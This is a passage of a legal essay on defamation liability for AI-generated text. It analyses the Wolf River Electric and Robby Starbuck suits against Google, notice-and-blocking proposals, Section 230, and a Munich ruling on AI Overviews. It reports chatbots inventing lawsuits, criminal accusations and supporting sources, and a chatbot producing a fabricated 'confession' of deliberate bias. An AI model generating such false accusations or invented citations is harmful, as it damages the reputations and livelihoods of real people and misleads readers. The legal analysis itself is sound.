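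The overviews differed from search to search. One dated the lawsuit to 2022, and another to March 2024, when the attorney general had in fact sued four solar lenders. Wolf River does not lend money. A third overview implied that the company had been part of settlements that returned more than $300,000 to consumers. When people typed the company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", and some overviews included advice to complain to the attorney general. Several customers did complain, which Wolf River attributes to the overviews.

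Unlike Riehl, these readers had no inside knowledge and saw little reason for doubt. At least one overview carried a notice that generative AI is experimental and that users should consult a professional for legal advice, but readers had to click "Show more" to see it.

Wolf River Electric lists several lost sales from March 2025:

| Date | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A customer cancelled, citing lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
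| 4 March | A prospective customer declined after reading online about a lawsuit | $26,400 |
| 5 March | A customer cancelled despite the chief executive's assurance that the claims were false | $150,000 |
| 11 March | A non-profit cancelled a solar and a lighting project, citing lawsuits | $174,044 |

The listed sales total about $390,000, far less than Wolf River claims to have lost. In a letter served with the complaint, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The listed sales are good evidence that readers believed the overviews, but they amount to less than 2% of even the smallest of these figures. Wolf River would have to connect the rest to Google with other evidence.

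Google responded that "mistakes can happen" with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But PPC Land reports that on 11 November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim that the attorney general was suing.

So far the courts have dealt only with which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court on 9 June 2025, which a defendant may do when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The deadline is 30 days after the defendant can tell that the case qualifies. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google could tell this from the $24.7 million letter on 14 March 2025 and had therefore missed the deadline, and he sent the case back to Minnesota state court. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a ruling on Google's fault, a trial date or a settlement.

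### Whether negligence is enough for Wolf River

A Volokh Conspiracy post describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have lost real business. But Minnesota law could require the company to prove actual malice.

Thomas Jadwin, who had set up a bond fund for Minnesota investors, and two of his corporations sued a Minneapolis newspaper over an unflattering article about the fund. The Minnesota Supreme Court treated Jadwin as a private person, who needed to prove only negligence. It held that a corporation suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. The court thought that corporate reputations deserved less protection than personal ones and that the public needed reporting on business.

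Google can argue that consumer fraud by the state's largest solar contractor would be such a matter. Wolf River can reply that an automated summary is not the investigative reporting the court wanted to protect, and that Google should not benefit from public interest in a lawsuit its own software made up. *Jadwin* did not have to decide whether a search company counts as a media defendant when its software writes the text.

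A great deal of money could depend on the answer. Volokh noted in June 2025 that four of the company's officers, whom some overviews apparently named, had later joined the suit. As individuals, they have a better claim to the negligence standard than the company does, but the company lost the contracts.

The original complaint alleged that Google published the statements "knowingly, intentionally, and maliciously", rather than relying on negligence. Wolf River would meet the stricter standard if it could prove this allegation. But the most telling facts in the complaint concern sources that did not support the text, which are better evidence of poor checking than of a belief that the text was false.

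### Negligent design and its difficulties

Eugene Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* considers a claim of negligent design, under which the company is at fault for leaving a feasible safeguard out of its product. One possible safeguard is a program that checks whether a quotation in the model's answer appears in a source. Under this theory, the plaintiff has to identify a precaution, which was missing from Walters's argument. Families suing over users' suicides make similar arguments about chatbot design.

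Wolf River's facts fit the theory well. A program that searched the four cited pages for the words "Wolf River" would have found that the attorney general's announcement and the news story didn't contain them. Such a check costs very little and could have stopped the software from citing either page as evidence against the company. It might not have caught the whole error, since the other two sources could have passed. To check those, Google would have needed a more capable program to judge whether each page supported the accusation, which would have cost more and made its own mistakes.

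Measured error rates can show how much a precaution would have helped. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a study which found that AI Overviews are regularly wrong and contain claims that the cited sources do not support. But a 2026 finding is weak evidence of what Google should have known in September 2024. Internal tests from before that date would be far more useful to Wolf River, especially if they covered accusations against small businesses.

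The most damaging internal document would probably describe a fix that the company tested and did not use. OpenAI's published figures, for example, show that the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length produces less than half as many responses with major errors as the main model. A plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would have used the slower version whenever an answer accused a named person of wrongdoing. The company could answer that this would require too much computing and delay answers too much. Both sides would then be arguing about actual numbers, although the improvement might be smaller for accusations than for responses overall.

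A fix that the company introduced after the injury is less useful to plaintiffs, because American rules of evidence generally bar them from using later repairs to prove negligence. Plaintiffs may sometimes use such a fix to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company denies that it was.

One objection to negligent-design claims is that, with hindsight, a plaintiff's expert can always think of one more filter. If juries accepted every suggestion, companies would in effect be strictly liable, as Cason feared. Requiring proof of the filter's cost, its benefits and its effect on the output in question answers much of this objection in principle, but it makes lawsuits long and technical. Even for newspapers, *Jadwin* acknowledged evidence that media defendants won summary judgment much less often in states with a negligence standard, and so spent more on trials and appeals.

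A narrower duty would reduce the burden. In *Gertz* the Supreme Court left open whether its rule would apply if a reasonably prudent editor would not have recognised that a statement could damage someone's reputation. A false claim that someone attended a particular dinner might be such a statement. Claims about crimes, frauds and government lawsuits are much easier to recognise as damaging, so a company could reasonably concentrate its checks on them.

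It is also unclear which industry's practice should set the standard. Google could compare itself with other search engines, while Wolf River might prefer a comparison with newspapers, which would not normally report a lawsuit without finding a record of it. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets its own industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies with fewer resources may not. He adds that courts would have to decide whether a company should have adopted new or niche techniques that work better than the usual ones, and that such disputes are expensive.

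Minnesota law gives plaintiffs some help here because, under *Jadwin*, a profession's customs are relevant but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Hand had taken the same position in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

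## Notice: how a complaint can give a company knowledge of a particular claim

Mark Walters could not prove actual malice, partly because nobody at OpenAI had heard of the embezzlement claim before he sued. People who discover a false claim like this can make the company aware of it by sending a complaint, which lawyers call notice.

Notice has limited value against a newspaper because the complaint usually arrives after publication, and malice depends on what the editors believed when they published the article. A chatbot, however, generates a new answer each time someone asks. If it repeats the accusation a week after the complaint, the plaintiff can sue over that later answer, which it gave after the company had received the correction.

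### Knowing that a claim is false and knowing that it will recur

In the earlier hypothetical, a chatbot falsely describes a woman as an embezzler. Once she complains and the company's staff check the court records, the staff know that the claim is false, but not whether anyone else will see it, because that depends on how users word their questions, on chance, and on which model version is running.

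A few tests can easily miss the accusation. If it appears in 1% of answers about her and staff ask about her ten times, the chance that they never see it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. They would need about 300 tests without a single accusation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even at a rate of 1%, if 5,000 people ask about her in a year, about 50 of them will read that she is an embezzler.

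In libel law, actual malice is about falsity, so a complaint that convinces the staff an accusation is false can be enough to establish it. Whether the model might repeat the accusation matters to publication, a separate element of the claim. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant publishes a libel by communicating it to a third person intentionally or through a negligent act. A company that fixed the problem, tested the fix and had good reason to think the accusation was gone can argue that a later repetition was neither intentional nor negligent. That argument would be hard to make for a company that ignored the complaint, since it had at least one example of its model making the accusation.

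### Starbuck's posts and letters

The most detailed American ruling on notice to an AI company comes from Robby Starbuck's suit against Google in the Delaware Superior Court. The events below are Starbuck's allegations, which the judge had to assume were true.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot, Bard, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. According to his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Bard listed articles, videos and books as sources, all of them invented or irrelevant, and also wrote arguments for putting him to death. On 13 December he posted about this on X and asked for a retraction, tagging Google's accounts, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard early and knew two of its engineers, contacted him the same day and asked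 him to email her the details.

He posted again on 22 February 2024 and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director working on Bard, who then followed him on X. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini.

The next dated warnings are two letters, of 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department. Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from the weeks that followed, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Claims Journal describes the suit as one about Bard, but the judge's opinion, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, notes that he does not seek damages for what Bard produced. Many of the 22 came from Gemma, another Google chatbot. Some of the false claims appeared repeatedly and others only once:

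| False claim about Starbuck | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|
| He took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | 15, 20, 21 and 27 August |
| He committed sexual misconduct, or women had accused him of it | 14, 21 and 26 August, 9 September, 1 and 9 October |
| He faced accusations of stalking and harassment | 16 and 19 August |
| He lied about having served in the military | 14 August |
| He had a 2001 conviction for assault | 9 October |
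| He shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to a crime | 17 October |

Google does not contend that any of this is true. When Starbuck sued on 22 October 2025, the company's spokesman said that a sufficiently creative user "can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", as PPC Land reported. This is a real difficulty for Starbuck, because an answer that only he saw would not count as published, and people deliberately probing the chatbot for errors may not have believed it. His best evidence on this point is that two strangers approached him in 2025 about things they or an acquaintance had read. One asked whether women had really accused him, and the other believed he had been at the riot.

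### What the Delaware judge decided

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice. For that motion only, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure.

Delaware sets a very low bar at this stage. A federal court asks whether a claim is plausible, but Adams asked only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Delaware's rules also let a plaintiff allege malice in general terms.

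Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false. Adams did not follow it, for several reasons. The Georgia court ruled after discovery, with testimony from an OpenAI expert that Walters did not rebut, whereas Adams had no evidence. She could not tell what warnings Google's users had seen, because Starbuck's complaint mentioned none and she would not accept the wording of Google's disclaimers without proof, as Google asked. Walters had also argued that OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT hallucinated, while Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem before any of the 22 outputs appeared, and that Google had deliberately built its software to defame him.

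The difference in notice may last, but most of the others could disappear once the parties gather evidence. Google can prove what its disclaimers said, call its own expert and produce its design documents.

Yet Judge Adams had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them, and she wrote that she did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. Google argued that Starbuck should have described their contents. Adams replied that Google had not attached the letters either and was asking her to assume that their contents were unfavorable to Starbuck. She wrote that Starbuck might win if the letters identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, and if those people could have acted but did nothing while other users kept receiving the claims.

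The dates make the first step of that scenario hard to prove in full. A letter of 12 August cannot have quoted an answer that Google's software generated on 17 October. It could have identified the same claim only if that claim had already appeared by the date of the letter. The claim about the Capitol riot quite likely had, since Starbuck was suing Meta at the time over a similar falsehood. This is less likely for the claim about the shooting, which appears in only the last of the 22 outputs.

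The ruling therefore allows Starbuck to seek evidence. Other judges can take little from it beyond the point that an allegation of earlier notice is enough to start discovery under Delaware's rules. Commentary on the case continues, including Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), but as of early December 2026 there is no public report of an appeal, a settlement or a further ruling.

Starbuck's suit against Meta ended without a decision on notice. Fortune reports that he learned of the false riot claim in August 2024, when a dealership unhappy with him posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot. He sued in April 2025, and his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), alleged that Meta refused to put things right. Haynes Boone reports that the parties settled four months later.

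### Whose knowledge counts

A company has no beliefs apart from those of its employees, and Google has thousands of employees. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required the plaintiff to prove that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Delaware's Supreme Court applied the same requirement in *Page v. Oath* (2022). Starbuck must eventually prove that particular people at Google who were responsible for the outputs knew that the claims were false or had serious doubts about them.

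It is unclear who those people are, because nobody approves a chatbot's answers. They might include the engineers who train the model, the staff who maintain its filters, the managers who decide when to release it, and the lawyers who receive complaints about it. Starbuck's posts on X are weak evidence that his complaint reached any of them. Executives at large companies receive more mentions than they can read. Sonnenberg knew Bard's engineers but may have had no authority over the product herself. Krawczyk is a better candidate, because he held a senior position on Bard and followed Starbuck after the second post.

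Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams found no binding authority requiring Starbuck to write to the engineers directly. She called the creation and management of such tools "certainly a team effort", and was not convinced that the legal department was outside the team. But she kept the requirement that Starbuck show what the responsible people believed.

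If courts read that requirement strictly, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints within its legal department. The engineers would not know about them, and the lawyers could say they had no control over the model. A plaintiff's best answer is *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a candidate for judge sued an Ohio newspaper. He had given it tapes that bore on the accusations against him, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that a jury could infer actual malice from a "purposeful avoidance of the truth". Deliberately keeping corrections from the people who could act on them looks much like purposeful avoidance. An ordinary delay in passing on a letter may be negligent, but it does not show the same intent. Whether a company knows what only its software has recorded is a related problem, which also arises when an automated system flags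 a dangerous user.

### The chatbot's "admission"

Starbuck also offered the output of Google's software as evidence. He alleges that Gemini, when questioned, generated text about a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with. Adams declined to dismiss this. She thought it possible that the software could examine its own programming and had accurately reported what it found, which would mean Google had acted deliberately. She called the theory sensational and said that discovery could test it.

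Volokh had already rejected this argument when Starbuck filed the suit. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he called the supposed admissions red herrings. In his view, a model's statements about the facts and the law are neither admissions by the company nor evidence of what the facts and law are.

Volokh's view is more convincing. A model produces text about its maker the same way it produces text about anyone else, and nothing in that process normally gives it access to executives' motives. The complaint itself contains a counterexample, a 2023 statement generated by Bard that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to Starbuck, which he says never happened. Gemini could have invented a confession in the same way.

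The same problem affects Starbuck's claim that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, because that number also came from the chatbot. Google pointed out that he wanted the court to reject the chatbot's statements about him but accept its statements about Google. Adams answered that she could not assume, in Google's favour, that the chatbot's output was never true. This is a fair application of Delaware's standard, but it does little to show whether the number is right. Google's usage records would be far better evidence.

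A chatbot's retraction does not show that the company knows an accusation is false. According to the complaint, Google's model Gemma generated a statement on 14 August 2025 that it had fabricated the accusations of sexual abuse, then produced similar accusations later that day. It could have generated both answers without any Google employee seeing them. As Volokh puts it, actual malice has to be on the part of Google the company, not of the AI.

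### How far a complaint reaches

A complaint identifies particular words, but the next answer is rarely identical. How much later output the notice covers may decide cases like Starbuck's.

If the people responsible at Google learned on 12 August that Starbuck had not been at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, they knew that all four later answers placing him there were false. This should be as true of a paraphrase as of an exact repetition. One answer said he was "photographed and filmed near the Capitol building", and anyone who knows he was not there knows that this is false too. American libel law looks at the substance of an accusation, so a company cannot escape liability by pointing to a change of wording, although a paraphrase may be harder for a filter to catch.

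It is harder to say whether a complaint gives a company knowledge of new accusations about the same person. Gemma kept changing the details of its stories about Starbuck. It named two accusers who did not exist in response to one query, and added a third in response to another. Someone who had checked the first two names would not have checked the third, but would have little reason to believe she existed. If the core claim is that women have accused Starbuck of assault, a new name is closer to a paraphrase than to a new claim.

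The shooting accusation is unrelated to the earlier ones, so no one could have learned that it was false from a letter about the riot or sexual misconduct. Starbuck could still argue from the unreliable-informant reasoning in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, under which a publisher may be reckless if it has obvious reasons to doubt its source. Suppose Google's staff had reviewed 20 criminal accusations that the software generated about Starbuck and found them all false. They would have had good reason to think the twenty-first was false too, without having read it. This is knowledge of a category, but one limited to a single person, so it is much more specific than a general error rate. A letter that mentioned one mistake would not support the same inference.

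Companies also replace their models every few months. Starbuck's posts from 2023 and 2024 concerned Bard, while the outputs in his suit came from later software. Adams did not disregard the posts, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a defective design. An employee who learned in 2023 that Starbuck did not admire Spencer still knows the claim is false after the model changes, but a test of the old model is weak evidence of how often a new one will repeat it. Starbuck's posts are even weaker as notice because they concerned Spencer and arguments for his execution, and none of the 22 outputs is about either. They are better evidence that Google had been slow to respond to complaints.

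### Booksellers and walls

Before chatbots existed, courts had to decide when someone who passes on another person's libel is liable for it. Bookshops and newsstands cannot read everything they sell. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, they are liable for a libel in their stock only if they know or have reason to know that it is defamatory. Telling a bookseller about a libellous passage in a particular book can therefore make the bookseller liable for later sales.

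Some courts have applied a similar rule to property owners. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a California case from 1952, someone had written on the wall of a tavern's toilet that a woman was sexually available, and had included her telephone number. Her husband rang the bartender and demanded that he remove the message. The bartender said he was busy and would get to it later. The appeal court held that a jury could find the owners liable for leaving the words up after they had a reasonable opportunity to remove them. An Ohio court rejected liability in a similar case, *Scott v. Hull* (1970).

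These cases show that a company can be liable for words no employee wrote, since the bookseller did not write the book and the tavern's owners did not write on the wall. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that AI companies should be at least as liable as booksellers once they know of a libel. He sees good reason to go further, because AI companies create the programs that produce the false text and have some power to make it less likely.

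One weakness of the analogy is that an AI company has more difficulty keeping the accusation from recurring. A bookseller can take a book off the shelf and stop selling it, and a bartender can wash the writing off a wall. An AI company usually cannot find one place in its model where the false accusation is stored and delete it. It can only make the model less likely to repeat the accusation or intercept the accusation before it reaches the user.

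Reason to know, a form of constructive knowledge, also satisfies the bookseller rule. Public figures would still have to prove actual malice, so they would need a complaint that led someone responsible to doubt the claim. Private plaintiffs could rely on a complaint that a careful company would have read.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Volokh has turned these rules into a procedure that he calls notice-and-blocking. It starts with a complaint that someone can check. In his example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man, R.R., and made up press quotations about him. A search of news databases would show that the quotations did not exist, and there was no record of any prosecution. After an employee confirmed this, the company would add the claim to its list of known falsehoods. The software would check each finished answer against the list before the user saw it, so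 the company would not have to retrain the model.

Under Volokh's proposal, the company would have to take reasonable steps fairly promptly. If it did, it would not be liable for knowing defamation even if some repetitions got through. A company that thought no reasonable filter could work would have to show this. Volokh thinks a company whose model scored near the top tenth on a bar exam could probably check its output for one person's name beside an embezzlement conviction. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the proposal as a sui generis form of developer liability, meaning one that fits no existing category.

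In a private plaintiff's negligence claim, notice also changes how the burden of a precaution compares with its benefit. Before a complaint, the company has to search millions of answers for unknown errors. Afterwards, it can deal with one known error by adding an entry to the filter's list, which is a small burden if the filter already exists. Refusing to do so would be hard to defend as reasonable care.

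Filters miss some repetitions of the accusation and block some answers that do not contain it. Suppose that 5,000 people a year ask about the hypothetical woman and that the model calls her an embezzler in 60% of its answers, or 3,000 times. A filter that catches 90% of these leaves 300. The company would know that the claim is false and expect those repetitions, so on a literal reading of the actual malice rule it would be knowingly publishing a falsehood. Volokh avoids that result by requiring only reasonable steps, but a court might well find that 300 repetitions a year made a better filter a reasonable step.

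A company could catch more by stopping its chatbot from discussing the woman at all. This would protect her from the accusation, but it would also hide information about her business, her publications and anyone else with her name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when they contained certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery.

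*Battle v. Microsoft* shows how difficult it can be to separate a false claim from true ones. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had presented him and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, as the same person. The text quoted by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, began with the educator's nickname, "The Aerospace Professor", and then, after the word "However", gave the other man's 18-year sentence. Much of the text was true of one man or the other. A filter that blocked the name together with the conviction would also remove true statements about the terrorist. To avoid that, it would have to determine which man each sentence was about. The case will probably not show what a court would require, because the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request and put the lawsuit on hold.

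Volokh concedes that users sometimes get around a model's safeguards by rephrasing their requests. He thinks this matters little for libel, because most people who ask about R.R. want accurate information and have no reason to evade a filter, and those who do evade it will probably know that the result is unreliable.

### Complaints that are themselves false

A notice may be wrong, and the person sending it may know that. Someone with a real fraud conviction has a reason to tell an AI company that its model hallucinated the conviction. If the company blocks every claim that anyone disputes, it avoids liability and the cost of checking, but its users lose access to true information.

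Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that a chatbot makes 10,000 accusations a week, of which 9,000 are true. Half of the 1,000 people it falsely accuses complain, and so do a tenth of the 9,000 it accurately describes. The company then receives 500 sound complaints and 900 unsound ones, so about 36% are sound. If it blocked every statement that drew a complaint without checking, it would remove 900 true statements along with 500 false ones. The proportions are invented, but they show that most complaints can be unsound even if wrongly accused people are five times as likely to complain as rightly accused ones.

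The actual malice rule offers some protection against this. In *Harte-Hanks* the Supreme Court noted that the press need not accept a bare denial, because people accused of wrongdoing often deny it. A message that only asserts "this is false" may therefore not give an AI company serious doubts. A complaint is much stronger if it gives the company something to check, such as a case number that belongs to someone else or a cited article that does not exist. Ignoring such a complaint would be closer to the newspaper's failure in *Harte-Hanks* to listen to tapes that were available to it.

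Volokh would limit the duty in a similar way. He is inclined to think that a company should not have to investigate who is right when its chatbot accurately reports an allegation from a credible source. But if the chatbot has made up a quotation that appears nowhere on the internet, he sees little reason to let the chatbot keep repeating it. Many hallucinated accusations are also easier to check, because a real lawsuit or conviction usually leaves a public record. Some real events leave no online trace, however, so a company that finds nothing about a private dispute cannot infer that it never happened.

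Checking a complaint costs money even when the answer is simple. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh acknowledges that allowing claims over AI output will lead to many more of them, "sound or not". He replies that newspapers already bear the cost of handling complaints. If the subject of a story tells a reporter that he never pleaded guilty, the reporter has to look into it, however many such calls the newspaper receives. But a newspaper chooses which people to write about, while a chatbot may produce claims about anyone whose name a user enters, so its operator could face far more complaints than any newspaper does.

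### Section 230 and *Zeran v. AOL*

In the United States, notice is mostly irrelevant for ordinary internet platforms. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a social network is generally not liable for a libel that a user posts.

The courts soon had to decide whether a complaint removed this protection. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive jokes about the attack. The person told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the T-shirts. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL, which said it would remove the first advertisement, but more appeared with new slogans. Zeran argued that Section 230 protected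 AOL only as a publisher, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor, like a bookseller who had been told about a libel.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it had notice, because distributors are a kind of publisher under the statute. The court was worried about false complaints and the burden of checking them. If notice created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and would have a strong incentive to delete whatever anyone objected to. Other courts have widely followed the decision.

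If *Zeran* covered AI-written text, Starbuck's letters would have no legal effect on Google's liability. Whether it does depends on who provided the information. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A user wrote the T-shirt advertisements in *Zeran*, but Google's software wrote the accusations against Starbuck. The Hoover Institution's discussion of the case, in which Volokh took part, therefore treats AI-generated content as unprotected by Section 230. None of Google's three arguments for dismissal invoked the statute.

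A company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. This argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a defamatory sentence from a web page and attributes it correctly than when it invents both an accusation and the articles supposed to support it, because only in the first case did someone else write the words. A summary of a real article lies in between, because the facts may come from the article and the error from the model. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that the analysis of immunity is closely tied to the technical details of how a system works.

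Judges have begun to address the definition in other kinds of cases. In *Bouck*, a suit over advertisements on social media, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform can become a creator of unlawful content through its generative AI tools. But the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the court made no findings of fact, the decision does not bind other courts, and the appeals court may never affirm it.

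Some commentators would rather amend the statute to make immunity depend on notice. Under a proposal from the James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, an AI company would lose Section 230 immunity for a hallucination only if it failed to act within a reasonable time after adequate notice. The claimant would also have to show actual harm, and the hallucination would have to be a concrete, fabricated accusation that the user had not requested. The institute wants the notice to identify the exact prompt and output.

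That last condition would make notice much less useful to victims. Someone who learns of a false accusation from a customer or a stranger often does not know what that person typed, and repeating the prompt may produce a different answer. The proposal would also take away a remedy that private plaintiffs may have now. A business that lost a contract over the first false answer could not recover for the loss, however careless the AI company had been, because nobody had yet complained.

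## Liability without knowledge: the Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

Germany's rule for ordinary search results is much like the one the James Madison Institute proposes for AI companies. A search engine is responsible for a false statement on a website it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews, the Google summaries also at issue in Wolf River Electric's suit. The court treated two false overviews as Google's own statements and ordered the company not to repeat most of the claims in them.

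### Two publishers and someone else's scam

The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. When people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". The regional court's judgment, cited as LG München I (2026), where LG stands for Landgericht (regional court), describes what appeared if users accepted the suggestion.

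On 20 January 2026 the overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. Six days later another began "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews linked the publishers to companies associated with subscription traps, which get customers to take out paid subscriptions without realising it. They also listed typical features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

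The publishers had nothing to do with those companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business, but the article didn't mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them to the companies.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

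After a hearing in April, the court granted most of what the publishers wanted in a preliminary injunction, a provisional order that a court can make quickly on the basis of documents and sworn statements. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers for up to six months. It must also pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher pays 10%. The court examined the claims one by one:

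| Claim about the publishers | The court's view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion built on a false connection | Ban |
| They have links to the other companies | False statement of fact | Ban |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion without a factual basis | Ban |
| They send bills after phone calls that never happened | False statement of fact, taken from the article about another business | Ban, for the parent company only |
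| They demand payment from people who have paid, keep changing names, withhold paid content and ignore enquiries | Damaging statements of fact that Google could not support | Ban |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it | No ban |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Not in either overview, and at most a conclusion readers might draw | No ban |

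German law protects opinions even when they are unreasonable, but gives them less weight if they rest on false facts. The court discounted Google's interest in free expression further because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It could still hold Google responsible for an opinion that nobody there held, because it based responsibility on offering and controlling the system. The lack of a human belief behind the output therefore weakened Google's defence, whereas it helped the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

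### Direct and notice-based liability

The publishers relied on sections 823 and 1004 of the German Civil Code, which courts use to protect reputations, including those of companies. A direct infringer causes a violation by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer contributes to someone else's violation. A search engine that only helps users find other people's pages is an indirect infringer at most. It becomes a direct infringer if it adopts the content, meaning that a reasonable user would think the search engine had taken responsibility for that content.

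In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, explained why search engines have only limited duties. They have no contact with the people who write the pages and cannot be expected to check whether each page is lawful before listing it. A general duty to check would threaten the existence of search engines, and the internet would be practically unusable without them. A search engine therefore has to act only when a concrete notice alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. General knowledge that some results are defamatory is not enough, and even specific knowledge may not be enough if the violation takes investigation to establish.

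Google also relied on a 2013 decision about autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for its search suggestions, because its own program produced them from users' earlier searches. But Google normally had to act only after learning of a possible violation. This precedent is more difficult for the publishers, because it required notice even for words that Google's software had generated.

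The Munich court held that neither decision applied. The overviews answered the query with their own wording and headings. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, Google had to accept responsibility for the results.

The court distinguished autocomplete because an overview gives an answer, whereas a suggestion is only part of a question. That explains why an overview can do more damage, but not why Google should be liable for suggestions only after a complaint and for overviews without one. The court had a better reason, which was that Google can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on, but cannot easily find out whether the claims on a stranger's website are true. Here, comparing the overview with its first source would have shown that the article was about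 somebody else. A similar check could have helped Wolf River.

The court added that users can manage without overviews because the ordinary links already make the internet searchable. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

### What an order to stop requires

Section 1004 was written to protect property. If a pipe on one person's land floods the neighbour's garden, the neighbour can demand that the owner stop the leak, even if the owner maintained the pipe well and did not know it was leaking. The order prevents further harm and does not punish the owner for what has already happened.

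The same reasoning applies to a direct infringer's false statement. The publishers had to show that the statement was Google's, that it unlawfully damaged them and that it might recur. Neither Google's general knowledge that overviews contain errors nor its specific knowledge of the error about Verlagshaus24 is part of this test. A court could therefore issue an order even against a company that had never received a complaint and had the best safeguards in the industry.

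Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition because its system had since revised the text through machine learning. Under German law, a company usually removes that danger by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappear, and Google had not signed one. The court also thought that the algorithms might produce the claims again. The variability of AI output helps a company argue that it could not have known about a particular answer, but here it counted against Google.

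In practice, direct liability differs most from liability after notice when a company has promptly corrected a falsehood. Under a notice rule, a company that promptly investigates a complaint and removes the falsehood has met its duty. A direct infringer may still have to sign an undertaking or face an injunction, even if it corrected the text within an hour.

Google had received two complaints before the search of 10 February, so the case did not test the rule on a company without specific knowledge. The court said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after notice. It left that question open but refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google could compare an overview with its sources in less obvious cases too, and had not done so even after the complaints.

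Few German cases are likely to test the point. Plaintiffs normally send a warning letter before they sue, partly because a plaintiff who sues without one may have to pay the costs if the defendant concedes at once. By the time a judge considers an order, the company will usually know of the particular claim.

### The protection for hosts

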